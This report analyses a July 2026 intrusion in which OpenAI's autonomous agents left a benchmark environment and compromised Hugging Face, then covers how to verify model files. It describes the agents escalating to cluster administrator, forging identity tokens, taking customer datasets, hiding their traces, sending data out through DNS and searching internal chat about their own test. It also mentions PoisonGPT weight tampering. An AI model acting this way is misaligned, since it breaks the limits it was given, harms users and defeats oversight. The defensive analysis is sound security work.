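| 24-hour tokens for a storage driver | Create pods anywhere in the cluster | The node could request tokens for other services |
| A privileged pod | Gain root on the node | No rule blocked pods with access to the host's files |
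| A shared connector's credential | Administer more than one cluster | A set-up error had put the connector in the administrators' group |
| A key to the company's private network | Reach internal systems from outside | The key was among secrets the agents could read |
| A signing key | Create valid identity tokens | The key was in the cluster's secret store |
| A credential for the code host | Change some private repositories | An automated service had write access |

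According to noze, the agents gained root on a node at 19:53 UTC on 11 July, joined the private network at 21:23 and became administrators at 22:43. OpenAI says they took under 13 hours to go from running code in one worker to having administrative and host-level access across several clusters.

The most damaging single step was the use of the shared connector, a cluster-management service account with a credential that worked in more than one cluster. trackr.live quotes Hugging Face as saying that the agents became administrators of two clusters within one second. OpenAI lists administrator-level access to one connected cluster and a privileged pod in another. The two descriptions are compatible, because anyone who can create a privileged pod effectively controls the node it runs on.

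The accounts also differ on how many machines the agents controlled. OpenAI reports root access on at least one production node, while trackr.live and noze describe a set of pods, spread across eleven nodes, that replaced themselves when deleted. If the latter accounts are right, deleting pods one at a time would not have removed the intruders.

On 12 July, the agents connected to the private network from their outside machine and reached 181 devices. They also took credentials for several cloud environments and the company's chat system. Swarm traces reports that they searched Hugging Face's Slack for information about their own test.

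### Node credentials in 2024 and 2026

Wiz's researchers obtained a node's credentials from a Hugging Face pod in 2024, and the agents did the same in 2026. noze reports that Hugging Face did not block pod access to the metadata service cluster-wide until after the July intrusion.

Wiz had tested the inference service, whereas the agents entered through dataset processing, so Hugging Face did not necessarily ignore the earlier warning. It may have fixed the first system and never examined the second, or a later change may have reopened access. The company doesn't appear to have said which. Even under the most favourable explanation, it had not ruled out the method everywhere on its platform more than two years after outsiders demonstrated it there.

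The cluster in the July 2026 intrusion restricted nodes more tightly than the one Wiz's researchers accessed, which favours Hugging Face. Wiz's researchers, acting as a node, could list every pod in the cluster. OpenAI reports that one agent with node credentials could read only its own node and pod, and that the cluster refused its requests for wider lists and for secrets.

The limit failed because a node could still request tokens for other services, including the storage driver, which could create pods. By default, newer versions of Kubernetes restrict where a token requested by a node can be valid, but not which service's token the node can request. According to trackr.live, this default very likely would not have stopped this step. An operator also has to reduce the storage driver's own permissions.

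### How the agents forged valid tokens

Identity tokens inside a platform are often signed statements, which might specify an account, the service that should accept the token and when the token expires. The platform signs each token with a private key, and services check the signature with the matching public key. This is fast because services don't have to query a central database for every request, but anyone who has the private key can sign a valid token for any account.

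The agents took such a key from the cluster's secret store. On 12 July they used a forged token to download a 731 MB private file from a user's account, according to OpenAI. The file belonged to CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark.

The user could not have prevented this with careful token settings. A fine-grained token limits only what a thief can do with that token, and an attacker who forges a signed token in the user's name doesn't need to steal one. Expiry dates, an organisation's approval rules and revocation also apply only to tokens that the platform issues. The platform has no record of issuing a forged token either.

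A service can still reject a correctly signed token if the token has expired or specifies a different service, or if a separate check shows that the account lacks the necessary rights. trackr.live therefore makes a narrower claim than some descriptions of a "master key". The forged tokens worked on the services the agents tried, but nobody has shown that every Hugging Face service would have accepted them. Users' own settings offer no protection on services that do rely on the signing key and the token's statement.

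Encrypting the stored key would not have helped, because Kubernetes decrypts a secret for any reader with permission, and the agents were administrators. A better method is to keep the key in a hardware device or cloud service that signs statements without releasing the key. An intruder could not copy the key, but could still obtain false signatures by controlling the program that requests them. trackr.live recommends a small separate program that checks each request before the key is used. Every signature then depends on another service, which adds delay and can stop logins if it fails.

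Hugging Face replaced the stolen key, but services keep a copy of the list of valid public keys and can accept tokens signed with the old key until they next refresh that list. If the platform removes a key at 09:00, a service that last refreshed at 08:50 and does so every six hours will accept forged tokens until 14:50. Short token lifetimes don't prevent this, because the thief can sign a new token as soon as one expires. Hugging Face doesn't appear to have published how long its own services took to stop accepting the old key.

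The company advised users to replace their access tokens, which protects them if an intruder copied those tokens, but only the platform can deal with a stolen signing key.

### Private code and a build that ran

OpenAI reports that its agents downloaded four private Hugging Face code repositories. A company can replace a stolen key, but anyone who keeps a copy of its source code can keep searching it for flaws.

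On 13 July, the agents changed a private repository and opened a draft pull request. This started the repository's automatic build, which ran code that contacted an outside address. Nobody merged, released or deployed the change. According to trackr.live, a rule limiting what the build system may execute stopped malicious changes to the build scripts, making it one of the few controls that worked.

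Nobody merged the draft pull request, but it shows that an intruder with write access to the code host could make a Hugging Face build machine run something without a reviewer's approval. The build sent out a signal, and the published descriptions of this step include nothing further. Researchers had already used an unmerged pull request at PyTorch to take control of build machines and then obtain publishing credentials.

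The accounts conflict on whether the agents changed a repository. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised commits, branches or workflow changes, but also that the agents opened a pull request, which normally requires a branch with at least one commit. OpenAI describes both a modified repository and a branch that somebody later deleted. The review's finding most likely refers to what remained afterwards, or to what reached released software. OpenAI's version is safer to accept because the company had no reason to invent a more serious action by its own models.

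### What changed between 16 and 27 July

| Subject | Notice of 16 July | Reconstruction of 27 July |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Two flaws, both described as running code | A file disclosure that ran no code, and a template injection |
| Customers' data | Still under assessment | Five datasets, plus records of search queries |
| Attacker | An autonomous agent system, model unknown | OpenAI models |
| Extent | Some internal datasets, service credentials and several clusters | Also a signing key and write access to source code |
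| Detection | AI-assisted monitoring flagged the intrusion | Monitoring connected the signals but did not alert the on-call team |

Most of these changes are normal in an investigation. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* defends the first notice as appropriately uncertain for that stage. This defense is fair on the question of customers' data, which Hugging Face had openly left unsettled.

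The correction about entry matters because an operator who read only the first notice might conclude that a service is safe if uploaded data can't run code. The file disclosure flaw first exposed production credentials, and exploiting it didn't require running code. That operator would have fixed the template and perhaps left the secrets where a worker could access them.

In the notice, Hugging Face correctly credited its AI monitoring with exposing the compromise. The correction about detection adds that the warning did not reach the on-call staff in time, which the notice had not disclosed.

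The reconstruction shows that the agents opened five customers' datasets. The names and files suggest that all five concerned ExploitGym and CyberGym. This was cross-tenant access, even though the intruders wanted only test answers. It contradicts an account published before 28 July by SANS, a security training organisation, which stated that, according to Hugging Face, no user data was taken.

### What "no evidence of tampering" covers

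On 16 July, Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces, and said it had verified that its container images and published packages were clean. The second finding is stronger. According to noze, the company compared the hashes of its images and packages with the expected values. An altered package would fail that comparison unless the agents could also change the list of expected hashes. The notice gives no comparable method for the millions of repositories on the Hub.

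How much an unsuccessful search should reassure anyone depends on how likely it was to find a problem. Let p be the probability of tampering before the search, and d the probability that the search would detect it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability of tampering is

p × (1 − d) ÷ (1 − p × d).

If p is 10%, the result is about 1.1% when the search would catch nine cases in ten and about 5.3% when it would catch only half. Both inputs are assumptions, but the difference shows why a search of unknown thoroughness deserves less weight than a comparison of hashes.

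The agents' behaviour is some evidence that tampering was unlikely. They were looking for answers, and altering a popular model would not have helped them. Adrien Carreira, who co-wrote the reconstruction, told Forlini that the agents made every destructive request to the cloud in a test mode that changes nothing.

Swarm traces found that agents tried to remove traces of their work, which makes the search harder. They also held 14 users' credentials, which adds to the difficulty because a change made with an owner's token looks like the owner's own commit. OpenAI reports that the agents repurposed a public dataset repository to hold private data, but does not specify whose repository it was. If it belonged to a user, the agents did change a user's public repository, though not in a way that would have harmed people who downloaded models.

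The statement also covers only alteration. It doesn't rule out reading or copying data, and the agents did both. They encrypted a 16 MB private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset. They also put secrets from a production cluster in public places, where other agents downloaded and decrypted them.

Hugging Face used network records to rule out a bulk copy of the dataset server's database. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* warns that such a result does not prove that no data left. Swarm traces showed that agents sent data out inside DNS requests, the lookups that turn a website's name into an address. This method suits small amounts of data, but a raw private key of the type the agents stole is under 100 bytes, so the volume of stolen data is a poor measure of the harm.

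### Was the platform poorly hardened?

*AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* cites Hugging Face's exposed production database as part of its evidence. noze blames three ordinary mistakes: giving the connector administrator rights, leaving the signing key within reach of a compromised cluster, and keeping the network key in an environment that ran outsiders' data. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* divides the escalation into twelve steps. In ten of them the agents read a credential, and in the other two they created a token from something they had read. Delinea sells products that protect credentials, but the reconstruction supports its description.

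Hugging Face concedes that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human attacker could have found them, according to techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. But the company argues that agents changed the speed and scale of the attack, and that they can test more paths, replace failed ones faster and leave defenders far more evidence to interpret. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* likewise identifies the operator's speed and autonomy as the new elements.

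The recovered actions give a rough idea of that speed. Over the whole campaign, the agents averaged

17,613 ÷ 107.8 hours ≈ 163 actions an hour,

or nearly three a minute, day and night. A person who tried one action a minute for eight hours a day would need about 37 working days for the same number. Human attackers use scripts as well, so the comparison flatters the agents, but it helps explain how they found so many weaknesses over one weekend.

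The weaknesses, such as a connector with administrator rights it shouldn't have had, existed before any agent arrived, so the speed of the attack doesn't explain them. Nor does speed fully excuse the missed alerts. SANS reports that the early probes looked unimportant one by one and fell below the alarm thresholds, which is a reasonable excuse for missing the reconnaissance. The excuse is much weaker for the evening of 11 July, when intruders were creating privileged pods and the monitoring had already connected the signals. Thirteen hours is a short time to lose several clusters, but it was enough time for an engineer to respond.

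The critics are therefore right about Hugging Face's configuration, but it is much less clear whether its competitors' configurations were better. SAP's internal services had no passwords in 2024, and the tests of GPU rental companies in 2026 found old, well-known flaws that had not been fixed. Hugging Face's faults are easier to see than most because few other platforms have faced a comparable attack and published the result in such detail.

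### Repairs and later findings

Hugging Face fixed the dataset flaws, rebuilt the compromised nodes and tightened the rules on which pods its clusters will start. It revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. According to SANS, the team rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean images because it couldn't distinguish scattered benchmark code from real malware.

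The agents had compressed and encoded much of their traffic, which made it difficult to find out which credentials to revoke. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen credentials, and the team found the rest after working out how to decode the traffic.

The investigators also lost time because they relied on an outside provider's models. They first gave the attack records to Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work because they treated it as an attack. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records from passing to another company.

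On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in an outside storage account that its agents had used, and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. OpenAI's investigation also found that on 26 May, more than six weeks before the July intrusion, its agents in an unrelated research run had found six leaked Hugging Face tokens belonging to strangers and used them to create a repository and a Space that relayed web traffic. OpenAI has no evidence linking this episode to the July intrusion.

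The Swarm traces investigation, published on 25 September, puts the number of agents at about 700. It also reports that they ignored a warning from Hugging Face, mapped its Kubernetes cluster and turned its workers into reusable infrastructure. The investigators worked from public information, so they could confirm parts of the story without relying on either company. The finding that nobody tampered with public models still depends on Hugging Face's internal logs, which the investigators could not examine.

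## What users can verify and what they must still trust

Users can't read Hugging Face's internal logs, but they can check a good deal about a downloaded file on their own computers. Each check concerns one or more of four properties:

- **Integrity:** the bytes are the same as in some reference copy.
- **Provenance:** the user knows who made the file, and how.
- **Safe loading:** opening the file runs no unwanted code.
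- **Sound behaviour:** the model does what its publisher claims.

None of these implies another. Each model in the table below has three of the properties and lacks the fourth.

| Model | Integrity | Provenance | Safe loading | Sound behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory's safetensors file after a failing disk flips one unimportant bit | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A good safetensors model from an anonymous account | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
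| A laboratory's accurate model in a pickle that secretly sends it each user's files | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| A laboratory's safetensors model for spotting skin cancer, trained on wrongly labelled images | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Malicious software can pass both integrity and provenance checks. Version 8.3.41 of Ultralytics reached users exactly as published and with a genuine signed build record, but it mined cryptocurrency on their computers.

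### "It is a safetensors file, so it is safe"

This argument holds only if the file contains no code, the file is the author's, the loader and accompanying files are safe, and nobody has altered the weights to make the model misbehave. The format helps only with the first condition.

That claim is well founded. Formats that describe a whole network are harder to secure. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) examined two of them, from the libraries Keras and Skops, in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. Both libraries store the description as JSON, a plain-text data format, and both advertised secure loading. The researchers found six previously unknown flaws that let a hostile file run any code. In one, the file listed an operating-system command as a layer of the network, and Keras imported and ran it.

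Safetensors avoids this problem by leaving out the description of the network, which then has to come from a configuration file and a library. Until version 5.3.0 of Transformers, an attacker could use the configuration file to make the library run code. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, the attacker put the name of their own repository in one field of `config.json`. When a user loaded the model in the ordinary way, even with its weights in a valid safetensors file, Transformers downloaded Python code from that repository and ran it with all the user's permissions.

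Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for image-generating models, had related flaws, which the security company Zafran found and Infosecurity Magazine's *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* describes. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded it at another, so an attacker could have something harmless checked and different code loaded. If the user named no custom component, the library turned Python's empty value, `None`, into a file name and looked for `None.py`. The check ignored that file, but the loader ran it. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in diffusers 0.38.0 on 1 May 2026. Zafran also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged.

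A security setting can also have no effect without the user knowing. Keras ignored its `safe_mode` option, without a warning, when a user switched it on and loaded a model in the older HDF5 format. Google's security team at first declined to treat this as a flaw, telling the researchers that it "won't treat Keras safe_mode as a security boundary". The Keras developers fixed it in version 3.11.3.

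Hugging Face marks a model "Safe" when its scanners find no problem. Digregorio and colleagues showed that exploits for the new flaws could get past those scanners. Their survey of people who work with machine learning also found that such wording strongly affects how safe users feel. A more accurate label would be "no known problem found".

The safetensors format also doesn't prove that a file came from the model's author. A conversion bot can write a safetensors file, and so can anyone who registers an abandoned account name.

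Altered weights are the hardest to detect. In 2023 the company Mithril Security edited an open language model to name the wrong person as the first on the Moon but otherwise answer normally. The company uploaded the model, PoisonGPT, under a name one letter away from EleutherAI's. The attack did not depend on code running when somebody loaded the model, so a safetensors version would have given the same false answer.

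Testing finds general faults much more easily than planted ones. Suppose that a model misbehaves only when a request contains a certain phrase, which occurs in one ordinary request in a million. The chance that 10,000 ordinary test requests reveal it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1%.

We can safely conclude only that a sound library can read the weights without running code from them, but this protection is still useful. Digregorio and colleagues report that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and flagged 51,700 models, about 3.7% if each model has its own repository. Protect AI counts both unsafe and merely suspicious findings, so the share with working malware is probably much lower.

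### Hashes, revisions and signatures

The usual checks differ in who holds the key, if there is one, and therefore in which attackers they stop.

| Check | Who holds the key | Whom it stops | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash from an independent source | There is no key | Anyone who alters the file after the source computed the hash | Anyone who altered it earlier |
| Fixed revision | There is no key | An owner, token thief or new holder of the name who changes the repository later | An intruder in the Hub, unless the user recomputes the hashes |
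| Signed commit | The author | A thief who has the author's token but not the key | A thief who has both |
| OpenSSF signature by the author | The author, or nobody for more than a few minutes | Anyone who alters the release after signing, including its host | A thief who can sign as the author |
| OpenSSF signature by the hub | The hub, in effect | Someone who can alter stored files but can't sign | An intruder who controls the hub's login system |
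| Provenance attestation | The build service | Someone who uploads a file built elsewhere | Someone who alters the source or the build |

None of these checks helps against an author who publishes a bad model.

A file's SHA-256 hash, a common kind of hash, changes completely if a single bit of the file changes, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same hash. If an intruder on the Hub can replace both a model and the hash on its page, the two will still match, so a match is little evidence that the Hub hasn't been compromised. Comparing the hashes does catch an incomplete download.

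A user can get an independent hash from the author's website, a printed paper or a colleague who downloaded the model earlier. The user can also record a hash at the first download, which reveals later changes but not changes made before it.

When a user pins a revision by its commit hash, the client ordinarily requests that commit from the Hub and accepts what comes back. To verify the files, the user has to recompute the hashes. The commit covers the pointer file, which contains the SHA-256 hash of the weights, so a user who has the right commit hash can verify everything in that revision, including the weights.

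Requesting a fixed revision would have stopped one of Zafran's attacks on diffusers. The library fetched a model's configuration in two requests about 0.3 seconds apart, and an attacker could change the file in between. With a fixed revision, both requests return the same file. The `None.py` attack would still have worked if the revision already contained that file. Developers can use Bandit, a free code scanner, to search their own programs for downloads that don't specify a fixed revision. Red Dot Rocket's *Silent Injection* describes a suitable Bandit rule.

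Hugging Face shows a badge beside commits that authors sign, but checking a signature independently requires the author's public key. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) reports that Hugging Face didn't expose its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on its website to learn which signatures were valid. Users must therefore trust Hugging Face's verification unless they get the author's public key elsewhere and check the signature themselves.

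OpenSSF, an industry foundation for open-source security, has a standard for signing whole models. The author's program lists every file in the release with its hash, then signs the list, as Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. The signature is a separate file, so the author doesn't have to repackage the model. Authors can use a company certificate, their own key or "keyless" signing through Sigstore, a free signing service.

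Keyless signing uses a temporary key. The author logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that links a new key to that account. The author's computer signs the list and discards the key. As *Sentry* (2025) describes, Sigstore also records identities and signatures in a public log, where an organisation can look for signatures it didn't make. The author has no long-term key to lose but depends on the login provider. Users must specify whose signature they expect, because an attacker can make a valid one in the attacker's own name.

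How much a signature protects users depends on which files the author signs. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other small files that people often add or change after signing the weights. Signing the entire release and checking the signature before every use would have prevented the attack.

A provenance attestation adds a record of how the file was made. Google (2023) recommended one such system, SLSA, because users may need to know more about a model than a signature can establish. The build service signs a statement of what it built and from which inputs. This helps only if the build service is sound. Google (2025) makes the same reservation about signing a model at the end of training, saying users can trust the result "assuming the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised".

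### How many publishers sign

Signing tools are now easy to get. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announced version 1.0 of a free program that signs or verifies a model with one command. NVIDIA shows a "Signed Models" badge in its NGC catalogue, and users can check the signatures themselves with the same tools.

Kaggle has prototyped a signing method that required nothing new from authors, which is a large advantage. The platform signed each model during the upload, using the uploader's Kaggle identity, then checked the signature and displayed the result. But users still had to trust Kaggle, because it vouched for the uploader, obtained the certificate and displayed the result of the check. An intruder who stole the key behind a platform's logins, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, might be able to sign as any author, though the public log would leave a trace outside the platform.

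OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists NGC and Kaggle as hubs that have integrated OpenSSF's standard, but it calls the Kaggle work an experiment. The listing is therefore weak evidence that ordinary Kaggle models are signed.

*An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face model repositories, or 0.21%. Only two verified organisations had any signed commits. No newer count seems to exist, and the share may have risen, but the 2026 study of template attacks still describes signing of whole releases as rare on open hubs.

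Low adoption weakens signatures even for the few who use them. When almost nobody signs, a missing signature doesn't raise suspicion, so a thief with a stolen token can upload an unsigned file. Signing protects users whose software rejects unsigned files, but in 2023 such software would have rejected nearly every model on Hugging Face.

### Signed originals and unsigned copies

Many people run a smaller GGUF copy of a model that somebody else has quantised, rather than the files that the laboratory signed. The person who made the copy can sign it, but the signature proves only who made it. To show that the copy is faithful, somebody has to repeat the quantisation and get the same bytes. Independent builders can do the equivalent for ordinary software, reproducing over 96% of the packages in a recent version of the Linux system Debian.

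Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, measured the same thing for models. They examined the 200 most downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 were usable. None recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion, partly because GGUF has no field for the compiler and its settings. For 148, the original weights and any calibration data seemed to be available, so the main gap was in record-keeping.

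The researchers then tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories. They succeeded with one using only what the publisher had disclosed on the models' pages. After they added two missing details, they could reproduce seven on x86, the most common type of server processor. The missing details were which arrays of weights the publisher had kept at higher precision and whether the compiler had merged multiplications and additions into single steps. A merged step rounds once instead of twice, and that tiny difference can lead the program to choose another scaling factor and store different weights. Switching merging off had no measurable effect on the quality of the model they tested.

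Publishers also have to supply their calibration data, which guides the rounding. Liu and Tsai recomputed one model's data from the same text, and none of the 186 sets of values matched the originals exactly. Using the recomputed data changed 141 of the finished model's 335 arrays.

Accepting a nearly identical copy of a model would be risky. In one set of tests, tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights (14 million in a model with 7 billion) could be indistinguishable from the ordinary differences between untampered copies. The statistical test did not detect a targeted change to one part of the model.

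Even an exact match doesn't show that a model behaves well, since a faithful copy of a malicious model is also malicious. An author can prepare weights that behave well at full precision but badly after quantisation, even if whoever quantises them is honest.

### Checking the bot's copy of one model

Converting a pickle to safetensors involves no rounding, so an exact comparison is much easier. Suppose a company wants to use a laboratory's model with 7 billion weights. The laboratory has published only a 14 GB pickle, and SFconvertbot has proposed a safetensors copy. The company could proceed as follows:

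1. One machine downloads the pickle and its companion files at a fixed commit, and the bot's copy from the pull request. It computes a SHA-256 hash for each file. If the laboratory has published the pickle's hash on its own website, the company compares the two.
2. A new virtual machine with no network connection and no credentials opens the pickle in PyTorch's restricted mode and writes its own safetensors file. The company then deletes the machine.
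3. Another machine compares the company's file with the bot's. For every tensor, or array of weights, it checks the name, the shape, the number type and a hash of the raw bytes.
4. An engineer reads the configuration and any templates. The company then records the hashes of all the files it will use, in a place that the mirror's administrators can't change.
5. The company puts its own converted file and the companion files on a private mirror, a server that holds approved copies. Its programs load models only from there, check the hashes first and refuse custom code.

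The company has to compare the files tensor by tensor because two correct safetensors files can have different headers and therefore different hashes. Liu and Tsai did the same with GGUF files, where the quantising program writes a path from the local computer into the file. The company also has to allow for tensors that one converter stored once and the other stored under two names.

If 290 of 291 tensors match, the bot may have converted an earlier revision, or the mismatch may have another innocent explanation, but the company shouldn't accept the bot's copy until it has found one. The mismatch could also be a deliberate edit, since Mithril Security's editing method changed weights in a single layer.

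If all 291 match, the bot's copy holds the same numbers as the pickle. This is good evidence about the converter but almost none about the Hub, which delivered both files. If an intruder had replaced the pickle before the bot converted it, all 291 would still match. Only the hash from the laboratory's website, used in the first step, could reveal the replacement.

The company will use its own file, so it doesn't strictly need to compare it with the bot's copy, but doing so might reveal a fault in the company's conversion. Publishing the result would also help people who can't do the work themselves, although they would then have to trust the company.

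The trusted set changes like this:

| Member | Loading the bot's copy from the Hub | Loading from the mirror |
|---|---|---|
| The model's author | Yes | Yes |
| Others who can write to the repository | At every download | Only up to the chosen commit |
| The bot's account, code, packages and machines | Yes | No |
| The Hub, its storage and its delivery network | At every download | At one download |
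| The libraries that load the model | Yes | Yes |
| The company's converter and virtual machine | No | Once |
| The mirror's software and administrators | No | Yes, but a hash check would expose a changed file |
| Whoever keeps the record of hashes | No | Yes |

The second list is longer than the first. The company has still gained something, because it chose the new members itself and can inspect them, and because it now depends on the Hub for one download instead of hundreds. Suppose an intruder can alter the model on the Hub for five days in a year. A company that downloads it afresh every day is certain to receive the altered file. One that downloads it once, on a random day, does so with probability

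5 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.4%.

If the company copied a bad file, however, its mirror keeps serving that file after Hugging Face has repaired the original. Someone therefore has to follow security announcements, compare the stored hashes again after each incident, and bring in the author's corrections, which no longer arrive automatically.

A mirror also adds its own weaknesses. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment by exploiting Artifactory, a package server commonly used for private mirrors. Willison (2026) counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI in the release notes for the repaired version. Loading a model from a local copy can also be unsafe. One of Zafran's attacks on diffusers skipped the check for custom code when the library loaded a model from the user's own disk.

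An engineer might need a day or two to read the configuration and set up the virtual machine for the first model, and much less time for the next. That effort is reasonable for a model that handles customers' records. A student who wants to try five models in an afternoon gets most of the benefit from safetensors files, fixed revisions, up-to-date libraries and a computer account with no important passwords on it.

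### Self-hosting and confidential computing

A mirror changes where the files come from. A company that runs the model on its own machines also keeps its prompts and results away from the platform and other tenants, but it has to trust its own administrators, its hardware suppliers and its ability to install fixes promptly. A bank with a security department may secure its machines better than a start-up platform would, but a laboratory with one part-time administrator probably won't, and it may have nobody to notice an intruder outside working hours.

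A company that rents GPUs from another company no longer has to trust the model platform, but it must trust the rental company's network, administrators and possibly shared nodes. The 2026 tests of GPU rental companies found that several had not fixed old flaws, so a company that leaves a large platform for a cheap rented server may be worse off.

Confidential computing is meant to let people use somebody else's machine without its operator reading their data. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory and keeps the cloud company's software out of it. It also computes a hash of the program that starts inside the virtual machine and signs a statement of the result with a key that traces back to the chip maker. The user's computer checks this statement, called a remote attestation, and sends its prompts or decryption keys only if the hash is the expected one.

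Hardware attestation shifts the user's trust from the cloud company's administrators, its hypervisor and the other tenants to the chip maker, the chip's built-in software and whoever supplied the expected hash. If the platform supplies that hash, the user is still relying on the host they are trying to check. Independent programmers can solve this if the source code is public and they can rebuild the program to the same hash. The chip makers usually don't claim to protect against some attacks by people with physical access to the machine, so the user must still trust the operator to some extent.

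The attestation also doesn't show that the program is secure. In July 2026, Hugging Face's dataset workers were running the company's genuine software when the agents made them evaluate a hostile template. Those workers would have passed an attestation check, and the injected code would have run inside the protected memory. Confidential computing protects against a machine's operator, but most attacks on hosting platforms since 2024 came from customers.

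For models, the processor or a trusted program also has to measure the weights, which may take up hundreds of gigabytes. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that several parties, including a quantising service, may have worked on one model, and each needs to vouch for its own part. It also notes that existing methods have to measure the whole model again after fine-tuning (further training on new examples), even if only some of the weights have changed.

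Users can't inspect most of this hardware and software, so they rely on people who can. Trail of Bits' *SafeTensors* (2023), an entry in the company's list of published work, links to a September 2026 audit of the server memory in Private AI Compute, Google's cloud service for processing personal data without exposing it to Google's staff.

### What audits and certificates tell an outsider

An audit report shows that named people examined a particular version of something for a limited time. The safetensors audit involved two weeks of work in March 2023, which is reasonable for a small library. EleutherAI and its partners used the result to justify making the format their default. The audit did not cover the live conversion service, whose risk Dahlgren and colleagues had to leave unrated, or any changes Hugging Face has made since.

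A useful audit report states what the auditors did not examine as well as the faults they found. An outsider learns more from Trail of Bits' 27 findings on Gradio, with a note on the fixes, than from an announcement that a company has "passed" a review.

Certifications cover more ground in less detail. A SOC 2 report, which business customers often request, gives an accountant's opinion on whether a company has the security controls it describes. A Type 2 report also covers whether those controls worked over a period of months. An ISO 27001 certificate covers how a company manages security risks. Either can show that somebody reviews access rights regularly, but is unlikely to show that a particular service account has administrator rights on several clusters. Companies also often share the full SOC 2 report only with customers who agree to keep it confidential.

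### The duty to report incidents in the European Union

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of software and connected devices to report attacks that exploit a flaw in their product and severe incidents that affect its security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, they have 24 hours from becoming aware of either event to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a full notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited flaw, and within a month for a severe incident.

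The reports go to authorities, not to the public. Before the Act, companies mostly disclosed flaws voluntarily. Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues (2026) expect in *Get Ready* that the new reporting duty may also increase pressure on companies to tell customers. The Act itself requires manufacturers to inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users, but people who are still deciding whether to rely on a company may not be told.

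The duty also leaves out much that outsiders would want to know. TechTarget notes that it excludes flaws a manufacturer fixes before anyone exploits them. It would cover almost none of the weaknesses that Wiz and HiddenLayer found, unless criminals had also exploited them.

It is less clear how far the duty reaches model hubs, because it applies to products and the Hub is mainly an online service. However, the Act also covers remote processing that a product needs to work. Free software has lighter rules. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), from the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, explains that open-source stewards must report only to the extent that they take part in developing the product. Stewards are organisations that support free software without selling it, which may describe the Linux Foundation as the new home of safetensors. The Act's security requirements for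 products apply only from December 2027, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*.

The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face happened two months before the reporting duty applied. Even under the new rules, the 24-hour deadline starts only when a company becomes aware of an incident. Hugging Face's monitoring linked the signals that weekend but did not alert the engineers on call. A company with weaker monitoring might not have detected the intrusion at all, in which case it would not have had to report it.
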